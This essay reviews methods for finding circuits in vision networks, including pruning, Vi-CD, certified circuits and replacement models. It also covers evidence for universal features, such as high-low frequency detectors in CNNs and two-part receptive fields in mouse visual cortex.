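A researcher chooses a behaviour, such as recognising zebras, and collects images that involve it. They then represent the network as a graph of components and connections, and choose a number that measures the behaviour, such as the network's score for "zebra". A program removes parts of the graph, keeping those that this number depends on. The researcher doesn't have to guess beforehand what the parts detect, but the search doesn't reveal this either.

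### Faithfulness and completeness

A circuit is faithful if it still produces the behaviour when the rest of the model no longer contributes. To remove a component, the program replaces its activation with a reference value, which may be zero, an average, or the value it has on a different image. Let *m*(*G*) be the average score of the full model, *m*(*C*) the score when only the circuit is intact, and *m*(∅) the score when the program has replaced everything. *Seeing Through Circuits* counts a circuit as faithful if the loss is at most some small number ε. Another common measure is the share of the score that the circuit recovers:

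$$m(G)-m(C)\le\varepsilon,\qquad \text{recovered share}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

Completeness is how much of the behaviour the circuit accounts for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, suggest several ways to measure it. One is coverage, the share of inputs on which removing the circuit changes the score by at least a chosen amount τ. If $m_x$ is the score on image *x* and *G* \ *C* is the model without the circuit, then for *N* images

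$$\text{coverage}=\frac1N\sum_x \mathbf 1\big[\,|m_x(G)-m_x(G\setminus C)|\ge\tau\,\big]$$

where **1** counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the zebra score averages 10 for the full model, 9 for the circuit alone and 2 with everything replaced. The loss is 1, and the recovered share is (9 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.875. Removing only the circuit lowers the score on five photographs by 8, 7, 4, 1 and 0. With τ = 2, coverage is 3/5, or 60%.

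The average drop is 4, half the drop of 8 from replacing the whole model. So the circuit can produce most of the behaviour alone, but the rest of the model can produce half of it without the circuit. Barez and colleagues point out that many behaviours have redundant pathways like this. A test that runs only the circuit cannot detect them.

### Pruning for a single feature

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, start from the problem that hand-drawn circuit diagrams don't show how much of a neuron's response would remain without the connections they omit. For example, a researcher who explains a car neuron by its connections to window, wheel and car-body neurons ignores all its other connections.

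Their program looks for a small set of kernels that preserves the response of one feature *f*. A kernel is the grid of weights between one pair of neurons. If θ stands for the original weights and $\bar\theta$ for the pruned ones, the goal is

$$\min_{\bar\theta}\ \sum_i\big|f(\theta;x_i)-f(\bar\theta;x_i)\big|\quad\text{with at most }\kappa\text{ kernels kept}$$

The program either keeps a kernel unchanged or sets it to zero. It does not retrain the network afterwards, because retraining could create a new circuit instead of exposing the existing one.

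There are far too many combinations of kernels to try them all, so the program estimates the importance of each kernel separately. In the version that Hamblin and colleagues used most, it takes the activation *a* that the kernel contributes at each position, multiplies it by the gradient of *f* with respect to that activation, and averages the absolute values:

$$S=\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}\Big|a_{h,w}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}}\Big|$$

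*H* and *W* are the height and width of the grid of activations. The program then keeps the κ kernels with the highest scores. This worked better than keeping the kernels with the largest weights, since a large weight may connect the feature to neurons that contribute little to it.

One AlexNet neuron, conv3:56, has 12,864 kernels leading to it. When all but 13 were removed, its activations on 2,000 photographs still correlated highly with the originals. The image optimized for the full neuron looked complicated, but the pruned circuit responds mostly to a magenta dot to the right of centre. Most neurons' circuits cannot be pruned this far. In a copy of AlexNet trained to use fewer weights, all 896 neurons tested kept a correlation above 0.99 with half their kernels, but results varied widely with heavier pruning.

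Correlation is a lenient measure because it ignores scale. If a neuron's activations on three images are 10, 20 and 30 and the pruned version gives 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is perfect, although later layers would receive a signal ten times too weak. The study also took the absolute value of the correlation, so a pruned neuron with reversed responses would score just as well. The results show that the pruned circuit distinguishes between images in much the same way as the original neuron, but not that it could replace the neuron in the network.

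### Separate circuits within one neuron

The same method can prune a network while preserving a neuron's response to particular images. Hamblin and colleagues applied this to conv5:9, a polysemantic neuron in the copy of AlexNet with fewer weights. The neuron responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. If the two share a hidden feature, a circuit that preserves the response to terriers should also preserve the response to cylinders.

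As pruning increased, the terrier circuit lost its response to cylinders well before its response to terriers, and the cylinder circuit did the reverse. The two circuits shared most of their kernels in the first layer and diverged in later layers. As a control, the researchers mixed the terriers and cylinders, split them at random into two halves and pruned for each half. The resulting circuits behaved almost identically.

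This is better evidence for superposition than the cat and car neuron in *Zoom In*, because it shows that separate computations produce the two responses. However, the evidence covers only two neurons in the study, this one and another that responds to monkey faces and written text.

The researchers also studied conv4:53, which appears to detect concentric circles. They drew quarter-circle arcs of many sizes and orientations and pruned the network to preserve the unit's response to one of them. The pruned circuit still responded to arcs of other sizes at that orientation but no longer responded to other orientations. A circuit pruned for a different orientation shared less than a tenth of its kernels with the first. AlexNet therefore seems to build this circle detector from separate parts for each orientation, each responding to arcs of different sizes, much as InceptionV1 uses its curve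 detectors.

### Circuits for concepts

Other methods start from a concept, such as a class of objects, and look for the units or directions in each layer that represent it. According to *Seeing Through Circuits*, Rajaram and colleagues extract circuits for a concept from functional connectivity, which is how activity in one layer relates to activity in another. Kowal and colleagues draw a "connectome", a map of how concepts in every layer of a network interact. Dreyer and colleagues split polysemantic neurons into purer features by finding the separate circuits that feed them.

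*Seeing Through Circuits* criticises this work for identifying components without modelling the connections between them. Suppose an attention head sends information about stripes to one later component and information about grass to another. A method that selects components must keep or remove the whole head, while one that selects connections can keep the route for stripes and drop the route for grass.

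### Vi-CD

Żukowska and colleagues select connections in vision transformers with Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD), which adapts ACDC, an algorithm for finding circuits in language models. Each edge in Vi-CD's graph connects an attention head or MLP to a later component that reads from the residual stream, and carries what that head or MLP added to the stream.

The program needs pairs of images that differ as little as possible apart from the object. For the class "zebra", it uses a photograph of a zebra (the clean image) and a copy in which one program has cut out the zebra and another has filled the hole with plausible background (inpainting). The backgrounds are nearly the same, so edges that carry only background information have nearly the same value for both images.

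Vi-CD runs the model on both images and stores what every component contributes. It then tests a candidate circuit by activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another. Let $r_u(x)$ be the contribution of component *u* on the clean image and $r_u(\tilde x)$ its contribution on the inpainted one. A later component *v* receives

$$\text{in}_v=\sum_{u}\big(i_{uv}\,r_u(x)+(1-i_{uv})\,r_u(\tilde x)\big)$$

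where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from *u* to *v* belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not.

For example, three components might contribute 5, 2 and 1 on the clean image and 1, 2 and 0 on the inpainted one. The full input on the clean image is 8. Removing the second edge changes nothing because its contribution is 2 on both images. Removing the first replaces 5 with 1, which lowers the input to 4.

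The search begins with every edge in the circuit. The program patches one edge at a time and measures how much this changes the target class's raw score, which the model later converts into a probability. If the change is below a threshold, the program permanently removes the edge and tests the next one in the reduced circuit. The threshold differs between models, and often between classes.

The order of the tests can affect the result. If two edges carry the same information and either is enough, the program can remove whichever it tests first. It must then keep the other, so the finished circuit contains only one of the two.

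### Fewer edges to test

Each head can receive input from every component in earlier blocks, so the number of edges grows quickly. Vi-CD reduces this number by giving all the heads in a block a single shared input node. For a transformer with 12 blocks of 12 heads each, the edges into heads fall from 10,440 to 870. The total, including edges into MLPs and the output, falls from 11,611 to 2,041.

The heads still send their outputs separately, and the model's computation does not change. But a circuit can no longer show which head in a block uses the information that arrives there. If one head uses the stripes and another uses the grass, both connections lead into the same node.

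### Sparsity and typographic attacks

Żukowska and colleagues tested Vi-CD on a transformer trained on ImageNet labels and on OpenCLIP. The main comparison was with edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of patching an edge instead of measuring it. It multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted contributions by the gradient of the score:

$$s_{uv}\approx\frac{\partial m}{\partial h_{uv}}\cdot\big(h_{uv}^{\text{clean}}-h_{uv}^{\text{corrupt}}\big)$$

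Here $h_{uv}$ is what the edge carries. Two forward passes and one backward pass give scores for all the edges, while Vi-CD has to patch each edge at least once. But the estimate assumes the score changes linearly, which can be far from true in a deep network. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two runs.

On the transformer trained with labels, Vi-CD circuits kept almost all the accuracy on the target class with less than 10% of the edges. EAP-IG needed about ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy, and plain EAP did little better than removing edges at random. The paper describes the test as covering every ImageNet class, but its appendix lists thresholds for only 20.

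A further test used typographic attacks on OpenCLIP. Writing "espresso" across a photograph can make the model label it as espresso. To find the responsible circuit, Żukowska and colleagues treated the photograph with the word as the clean image and the one without it as the corrupted image, so the circuit contains the edges that carry the word's effect. For each component in the circuit, they calculated the average direction *v* in which the word shifts its output *h*. They then removed the part of the output that points that way:

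$$h'=h-\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\Big)v$$

The number α sets the strength of the correction. The table gives averages over 13 attack words, with α set to reduce successful attacks by about 90%.

| Position of the text | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after | Accuracy without text before | Accuracy without text after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% | 2.8% | 57.0% | 55.8% |
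| Many small words | 39.4% | 1.6% | 57.1% | 55.7% |
| Along the border | 39.5% | 3.1% | 57.1% | 49.9% |

Applying the same correction to an equal number of random edges reduced the attacks much less. This supports the claim that the circuit carries the text's effect, although the correction also relies on directions that the researchers estimated separately.

In a related test, they inserted weapon words into captions and recorded how often OpenCLIP wrongly matched those captions to harmless photographs. Correcting along circuits for weapon classes reduced the rate from 11.7% to about 5%, but correcting along random edges also reduced it, to about 9%. Nearly half of the improvement therefore didn't depend on finding the right circuit.

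### Why circuits change with the example images

Żukowska and colleagues searched for each class's circuit 20 times, each time with a different sample of 128 photographs. About a third of the edges appeared in at least 90% of the runs for the same class. Two circuits for one class typically shared 60% to 80% of their combined edges, and larger samples gave more consistent results. The researchers suggest that the model has several overlapping circuits for the same task. Alternatively, the search may partly fit chance features of each sample.

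Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) take the second view in *Certified Circuits*. Their basic method for vision scores every channel on photographs of one class and keeps the highest-scoring share in each layer. Channels near the cutoff have almost equal scores, so swapping a few photographs can change which of them are kept. Some of these channels respond to things that merely accompany the object, such as hands and wrists for digital watches.

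To find the stable channels, Anani and colleagues repeat the search 1,000 times, deleting each photograph with 60% probability in each run. They keep a channel if it is in the circuit in more than 95% of the runs, after allowing for sampling error, and rule it out if it is in fewer than 5%. They also leave out the channels in between, which they call abstaining.

This is a form of randomized smoothing, which turns results under random changes into a worst-case guarantee. Suppose a channel is in the circuit in 96% of the runs, and someone replaces one photograph. The program deletes that photograph in 60% of the runs, so those runs stay the same. At worst, the channel drops out of the circuit in the other 40%, which leaves it in 56%, still a majority.

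With *r* changed photographs, the share of unaffected runs is $p^r$, where *p* is the probability of deletion. A channel above the threshold τ keeps its majority if

$$\tau-(1-p^r)\ge\tfrac12,\qquad\text{so}\qquad r\le\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}$$

For τ = 0.95 and *p* = 0.6, the limit is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one changed photograph.

Anani and colleagues state that the whole circuit stays the same within this limit, but they prove only that the majority does. A channel that falls from 96% to 56% no longer passes the 95% threshold, so a new circuit computed from the edited photographs could leave it out.

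### The cost of certification

A stronger guarantee requires more deletion. With a deletion probability of *p* = 0.99, the guarantee covers 59 changes, but each run keeps an average of only half a photograph from a set of 50. The main vision experiments used 50 photographs per class, so they certified only one change. With 1,000 per class, Anani and colleagues could certify 59 changes and still do better than the basic method.

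The extra computing time can be small. One ordinary search took about 1 second, and 1,000 separate searches took about 1,007 seconds. Storing and reusing each photograph's scores reduced the total to 2.4 seconds. This works because a photograph's scores do not depend on which others are in the sample. In Vi-CD, each decision depends on the edges already removed, so certifying its circuits could take far longer.

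### Circuits that outperform the model

On ImageNet photographs, certified circuits in a ResNet-101 reached 95% accuracy with 34% of the channels. Uncertified circuits reached 83% with 70% of them, and the full network reached 78%. On photographs selected because they fool classifiers, the full network reached 7% and the certified circuits reached 94%. For a vision transformer, certification changed the best accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points.

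Anani and colleagues conclude that certification removes misleading features and captures the concept better. But they tested each circuit only on images from its own class, so a circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100% on crocodiles. Setting other channels to zero can similarly bias a circuit toward its own class, because it removes evidence for competing classes.

Results on another dataset, ImageNet-O, make this explanation more likely. The paper describes the images in ImageNet-O as showing objects outside the network's 1,000 labels, yet certified circuits gave the expected label to 98% of them, compared with 81% for the full network. A higher score on these images cannot mean better recognition. A fairer test would also run each circuit on other classes and count false alarms.

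Żukowska and colleagues did something closer to this when they merged the Vi-CD circuits of two classes. They report that the merged circuit could tell the two classes apart without further training, which a circuit that always gives the same answer could not do.

A stable circuit can also include features unrelated to the object. If nearly every photograph of a crocodile contains water, the channels for water will appear in the circuit in nearly every run, and the method will count them as part of it. Vi-CD's inpainted images guard against this better because they remove the crocodile but keep the water.

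### The choice of reference value and metric

A channel's measured importance depends on the reference value that replaces its activation. Suppose a channel has an activation of 6 on a zebra photograph, 5 on the inpainted copy and 4 on average over all photographs, and that it adds its activation directly to the zebra score. Setting the activation to zero lowers the score by 6, setting it to the average lowers it by 2, and setting it to the inpainted value lowers it by 1. The same threshold could therefore include the channel in the circuit with one reference value and exclude it with another.

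Replacing a channel's activation with zero tests its total contribution, even if later layers rarely receive a zero from it. Using the inpainted value instead tests only the part that depends on the zebra. The resulting circuit is likely to leave out edge detectors and other components that process both images alike, even though the model could not recognise a zebra without them. A small Vi-CD circuit therefore cannot recognise zebras by itself, because it still relies on activations that the removed edges supply from the rest of the model.

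The metric matters just as much. If "zebra" leads the next class by 10 points in the full model and by 1 point in the circuit, accuracy is the same, but the lead has shrunk by 90%. Vi-CD chooses edges by the raw score and judges the finished circuit by accuracy, so it doesn't rely on a single metric.

Another problem with the condition *m*(*G*) − *m*(*C*) ≤ ε is that any circuit that scores higher than the full model satisfies it. A circuit with 95% accuracy passes when the model has 78%, but the two must give different answers on at least 17% of the images, so the circuit misrepresents what the model does on those images. The mismatch would at least show up as a recovered share above 1.

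### Preserving a score and explaining it

Automatic methods can cover far more behaviours than manual work. They also connect a circuit to the network's final output and make it possible to measure how much the circuit leaves out. The work on curve detectors did neither of these fully. It explained how the weights compute a curve, but not how much the curve detectors contribute to recognising a cup or a dog.

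However, automatic circuits explain much less about their parts. A Vi-CD circuit for zebras may show that a head in the third block sends something important to an MLP in the seventh, but not whether this is information about stripes, legs or the animal's outline, or what the MLP does with it. The circuits for two breeds of corgi share many more edges with each other than with the circuit for a revolver, which suggests that the edges reflect what the classes have in common. Finding out what the shared edges carry would require the tests researchers use on single neurons.

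Pruning for one feature comes closest to combining the two approaches. The circuit for conv3:56 has only 13 kernels, so it can be drawn completely, and an optimized image for each neuron suggests what that neuron detects. But the method requires a feature to start from, and most features' circuits can't be pruned to so few kernels.

Another option is to search for circuits in an approximate copy of the network, built from sparse features that people can describe, as in the residual replacement model for vision. Barez and colleagues warn that circuits in such copies may cover only part of the original mechanism.

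## The same mechanisms in other networks and in brains

Most of the circuits traced in detail come from one trained network, InceptionV1. The universality claim holds that similar features and circuits form in other models. Olah and colleagues wrote that to establish this, researchers would have to characterise a feature carefully and show that the same feature, and not just something correlated with it, forms in many models. They would then have to follow related features through several layers of each model and show that the weights connect them in the same way. In 2020, the team called its evidence anecdotal because it had not yet done enough of this work.

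### Other convolutional networks

Olah's team reported curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model it had examined carefully. It showed examples of both curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV1. The team also found a few low-level features in InceptionV3, in plain convolutional networks it trained from scratch, and in models trained on photographs of places.

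*High-Low Frequency Detectors* compares how deep the frequency family appears in four networks, where depth is the layer's index divided by the total number of layers.

| Network | Layer with the detectors | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | 29% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% |

All the examples are single neurons, not combinations chosen to imitate InceptionV1. The preferred orientations differ slightly between networks, but each family covers the full circle. The agreement in relative depth is less striking than it looks, because AlexNet has so few layers that moving the detectors by one layer would change their relative depth by more than ten percentage points. A version of AlexNet trained on images of places yielded only three candidate detectors.

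The team also factorized the weights of these detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50. In each network, as in InceptionV1, one factor's optimized image showed a fine pattern and the other's showed a coarse one, and the two factors' spatial weights were nearly opposite. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than similar-looking neurons because it concerns how the networks build the feature.

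However, it covers only one step of the circuit, and the earlier steps differ. AlexNet's detectors are in its second convolutional layer, so they combine first-layer filters directly, whereas InceptionV1 has two layers in between. The published comparison of curve detectors includes only images of the neurons, not their weights.

### Matching units by correlation

Comparing neurons by eye is slow and subjective. A program can instead run the same photographs through two networks and pair the units whose activations rise and fall together. If $a_n$ and $b_n$ are the activations of two units at image position *n*, their correlation is

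$$r=\frac{\sum_n(a_n-\bar a)(b_n-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_n(a_n-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_n(b_n-\bar b)^2}}$$

where the bars denote averages. Researchers use the name "Rosetta neurons" for units matched in this way across several networks.

Two units can be highly correlated and still detect different things. Olah and colleagues give the example of a fur detector in one network and a dog-body detector in another. Suppose that 1,000 photographs include 90 furry dogs, 10 short-haired dogs and 10 furry rugs. If the first unit fires at a fixed strength for anything furry and the second for any dog, they agree on 980 photographs and their correlation is 0.89. On a test set of only short-haired dogs and furry rugs, the correlation would be −1.

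A low correlation is also inconclusive, because one network may represent a feature with a single neuron while another spreads the same feature over ten. Universal sparse autoencoders address this problem by learning one dictionary of features for several networks at once. But their training rewards features that help reconstruct the activations of more than one network, which biases them towards finding shared features. Neither method shows whether the networks compute a shared feature in the same way.

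### Labelling 6,600 transformer features

Vision transformers are a harder test of universality because they have attention heads in place of most convolutions. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined DINOv2, CLIP, and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. The researchers used ImageNet photographs to train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. Each autoencoder keeps only the *k* most active features for each patch. They chose autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance.

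They then labelled 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in total, and cross-checked the labels. To test whether these features were easier to interpret than neurons, they rated a mix of the two without knowing which was which, as did sixteen students with no background in the field. Both groups found the features easier to interpret at every layer, although the middle layers were harder than the early and late ones.

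In all three models, the early layers had many features for colours and lines, and features for objects became more common in later layers. InceptionV1 shows the same general progression, but the early transformer features depend much more on the patch grid. One feature for L-shaped corners fires when a corner lies within a patch but not when the same corner is split between patches. A convolutional filter moves across the image in small steps, so it has no blind spots at fixed borders every 16 pixels.

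### Curves and positions

The researchers tested the label-trained transformer's curve features by drawing a curve in every patch and varying its angle and curvature. For each angle, they recorded the feature's highest activation over all patches and curvatures. Each curve feature in the second layer responded most strongly to a particular angle, and together these angles covered the full circle.

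This reproduces one of the main findings about InceptionV1's curve detectors, but at a smaller scale. The ten neurons in mixed3b prefer a radius of about 60 pixels, and an arc that gentle departs from a straight line by half a pixel across a 16-pixel patch. The transformer features therefore probably resemble the tiny curve detectors in InceptionV1's earlier layers more closely. Taking the maximum over curvatures also hides how selective each feature is for curvature. The test used drawings and a single model, so it is not evidence that the curve features of DINOv2 and CLIP are tuned similarly.

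The transformer also has features for position, which fire in certain rows, columns or patches whatever the image shows. To find them, the researchers calculated how much a feature's firing reveals about where a patch is. If the feature fires on a fraction $q_p$ of images at position *p*, and on a fraction *q* of all patches, this quantity, called mutual information, is

$$I=\frac1T\sum_{p=1}^{T}\Big[q_p\log\frac{q_p}{q}+(1-q_p)\log\frac{1-q_p}{1-q}\Big]$$

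for an image with *T* patches. They counted features above 0.05 as position detectors. A feature that always fires in one column of a 14×14 grid and nowhere else scores 0.26 with natural logarithms. A feature that fires equally often everywhere scores 0.

The position features together cover the whole image, and they become more diffuse in deeper layers. Language models have similar features. InceptionV1's early layers do not need position features because a convolution's outputs already form a grid, whereas a transformer receives position as an added code and has to represent it explicitly. So at least some features depend on the architecture, even when two networks do the same task.

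### How the replacement model finds circuits

The researchers treat each feature as a node and link it to features in the next layer. They average each feature's activation over all patches. A separate node at each layer represents the part of the residual stream that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

The importance of the link from feature *u* to a later feature *d* is

$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\cdot\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\cdot(u-u')$$

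where *m* is the class score minus the average score of all classes, and $u'$ is the median activation of *u* over the dataset. Suppose *u* has an activation of 3 and a median of 1. If raising *u* by 1 raises *d* by 0.5, and raising *d* by 1 raises the class score by 2, the link's importance is 2 × 0.5 × 2 = 2.

The program first selects the *k* features in the last layer that matter most for the class. It then works backwards, selecting the *k* features in each earlier layer with the strongest links to those already chosen. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so the researchers adapted a method that corrects them. They also combined the calculations for all patches, which made the search about 200 times faster, taking a few seconds per image.

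With three features per layer, the circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple begins with features for green. A feature for round shapes appears in layer 6, one for round fruit in layer 8, and one specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9.

In a circuit for "freight car", one feature responded to graffiti, which often appears on freight cars but does not define them. When the researchers removed such features for seven classes, the model got better at distinguishing the real objects from images that contained only the misleading feature. Its score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while overall accuracy barely changed, from 84.9% to 84.8%. This is good evidence that the model uses the removed features.

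### What the faithfulness scores measure

The researchers measured faithfulness, the share of the class score that a circuit recovers, on 1,500 ImageNet photographs. They repeated the measurement for circuits of different sizes, from no features to as many as the largest layer contains, and reported the area under the resulting curve.

| Method | Label-trained ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
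| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Neurons, full method | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Features chosen by their links, ordinary gradients | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Features, full method | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

The 94.1% figure summarises circuits of many sizes, including very large ones, so it does not give the faithfulness of a small circuit, such as one with three features per layer. The researchers also capped faithfulness at 100%, so a circuit that scores higher than the full model counts as a perfect match. The comparisons within the table are more informative. Features work better than neurons, and correcting the gradients improves the results considerably.

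Results for removing a circuit are harder to interpret. By the same kind of area measure, removing the selected features eliminated over 99% of the score in all three models, but removing random features eliminated 78% to 90%. In a third test, removing the earlier features in a circuit weakened the later ones by about 54%, compared with 31% to 36% for random circuits.

### A curve circuit in a transformer

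The same method can explain a feature instead of a class if *m* is the feature's own activation. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses it to trace a layer 3 feature that detects the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features in layer 0 feed a line feature in layer 1, which feeds a curve feature in layer 2. The layer 3 feature then combines lines and curves. The paper describes this circuit as mechanistically similar to those in InceptionV1.

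The order of the features is similar, but the transformer circuit leaves out the spatial arrangement that explains InceptionV1's curve detectors. In InceptionV1, the positive weights from lines and small curves follow the tangent of the larger curve. The transformer circuit averages each feature over all patches, so it can't show where the lines have to be. A feature that responded to the same lines in any arrangement could produce the same diagram.

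The links also connect one point in the residual stream to the next, skipping the attention heads and MLPs that do the computing. Some links may only reflect the stream carrying a feature forward. In the Granny Smith circuit, most of the strongest links connected features with very similar directions. To find out whether the transformer builds curves the way InceptionV1 does, researchers would have to trace which heads and MLPs combine the lines, and from which positions. The published example is also a single circuit in one of the three models.

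### Curves in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists have reported cells in area V4 of the macaque visual cortex that respond most strongly to contours with a certain curvature. Many of these cells' responses also depend on where the curve lies relative to the centre of a shape. For example, a cell may respond most to a sharp bulge at the top right. InceptionV1's curve detectors also respond to curvature, but their responses are not known to depend on the curve's position on an object. They mostly ignore which side of the curve is filled in, so an arch can activate them whether it is the top of a disc or the top of a hole.

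The resemblance is also weak evidence of universality, because biologists had found the cells first. Similarly, the model in *From Neural Units to Constant Curvature Representations of Contour Shape* agrees well with how people perceive shapes, but this does not show that individual brain cells compute curves the way the model does.

Olah and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter test. If researchers used artificial networks to predict a feature unknown in biology and then found it in an animal, that would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate.

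### Two-part receptive fields in the mouse

In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) found neurons that may fit this description. They showed awake mice 5,100 ImageNet photographs and used a microscope to record fluorescent signals of activity from thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1). They then trained a small convolutional network to predict each neuron's response to any image. On new photographs, the median correlation between predicted and recorded responses was 0.71 after adjusting for noise in the recordings.

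With this model, which they call a digital twin, they applied a form of feature visualization to a living brain. For each neuron, they optimized one image to produce the strongest predicted response. They then optimized 20 more to differ from one another as much as possible while producing at least 85% of that predicted response. The next day, they showed the images to the same mice. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image.

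To check whether any small change to the best image would keep the response high, Ding's team made control images by changing it in random directions. These controls were closer to the original than the optimized variants were, but they produced only 55% of the response to the variants.

Many neurons had a receptive field with two parts. A neuron responded to many different crops of the same texture in one part, but responded well only to one pattern in a fixed place in the other. Images built to match this description produced 86% of the response to the optimized variants, compared with 31% for images that used a texture throughout.

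About three quarters of the neurons preferred higher frequencies in the textured part than in the fixed part. To test whether the neurons respond to frequency boundaries, Ding and colleagues used hand-drawn outlines of birds in photographs to replace the bird and the background with striped patterns. For 99.1% of neurons, the most activating image contained a boundary. The two sides differed only in frequency for 39.2% of neurons, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. By contrast, most simulated simple and complex cells, the standard models of V1 neurons, preferred a single pattern without a boundary.

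### How close the mouse neurons come

The bird experiment took place only in the digital twin, so its result is a prediction about the mice. The twin is a convolutional network, which might favour such boundaries for reasons unrelated to the mouse brain. The simulated cells make it less likely that the test images caused the result, but they do not rule out a bias in the twin. The frequency effect on photographs was also small, with a median correlation between frequency and predicted response of 0.09 in the textured part and −0.14 in the fixed part.

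One experiment on real neurons suggests a closer parallel. A high-low frequency detector in InceptionV1 should respond less when plain grey replaces its coarse side. When Ding's team blanked out the fixed part of a neuron's best image, the response fell to 74%, and blanking out the textured part reduced it to 33%. Both parts contribute, though much less equally than the two factors in InceptionV1.

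The mouse neurons are also more specific than the two factors in InceptionV1, which respond to fine or coarse patterns in general. Replacing a mouse neuron's preferred texture with another neuron's reduced the response to 74%, and replacing the fixed pattern with random pieces of photographs reduced it to 55%. The mouse neurons therefore do more than compare frequencies, since their response also depends on a particular coarse pattern in a particular place.

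The wiring is largely unknown. Ding's team also used a dataset that combines recordings from a mouse with a map of its neural connections. Neurons tended to tolerate more variation than the neurons that sent them input, by an average of 0.16 on the study's index, but the difference was nearly as large (0.14) for nearby pairs without a connection. The result is based on only 19 sending neurons, and it does not show whether inputs for fine and coarse texture excite opposite sides of the receptive field, as they do in InceptionV1.

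The claims about universality became more cautious before publication. In the preprint abstract of *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), Ding, Tran and colleagues suggested that "universal visual representations govern both biological and artificial systems". They omitted this from the published abstract. In the discussion section, they write that the neurons closely parallel high-low frequency detectors and that the two may share a feature for finding boundaries.

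The study seems to provide suggestive evidence for a feature that machine-learning researchers had not expected in a network, but it seems to fall short of the strict test because nobody has shown that the mouse and InceptionV1 neurons respond alike to the same images. In a direct comparison, researchers would show mice the half-fine, half-coarse images that produced InceptionV1's tuning curves, including versions rotated by 180 degrees, and show InceptionV1 the images optimized for the mouse neurons.

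### Shared images or shared algorithms

Similar features may form simply because networks and animals receive similar images. Photographs contain edges, smooth curves and blurred backgrounds, and almost any system that learns from them may find these useful. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) describes Marr's levels, a common way to separate such questions: the problem a system solves, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. Two systems can solve the same problem with different algorithms. Similar features are evidence of a similar representation, but they don't show how each system computes it.

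The existing comparisons vary the architecture much more than the images. The convolutional networks in the depth comparison learned from ImageNet, and the places dataset also consists of photographs. The mice did not learn from ImageNet, so a shared training set cannot explain their neurons. But natural scenes could have given them similar visual experience, and the researchers measured their responses to ImageNet photographs.

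Researchers could test this explanation directly by training copies of one architecture on two sets of rendered scenes, one with distant objects blurred and one with everything in focus. If high-low frequency detectors formed only in the networks trained on blurred scenes, blur would be necessary for them. If they formed in both groups, differences in texture between objects might be enough. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* acknowledges that the family might not form at all on some synthetic datasets. That result would limit the universality claim to networks that learn from similar images, without refuting it.

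To test whether two systems share an algorithm, researchers need to compare their intermediate steps. For example, removing a network's line detectors would disable curve detectors built from lines, as in InceptionV1, but not ones built directly from edge filters. Unusual images can also help, because systems that share an algorithm should make similar errors on them. Combing, the curve detectors' extra response to short perpendicular lines, is a promising case because it recurs in many networks. The clearest test would be to train networks on scenes without wheels, clock faces and other objects that have such lines, and see whether combing persists.
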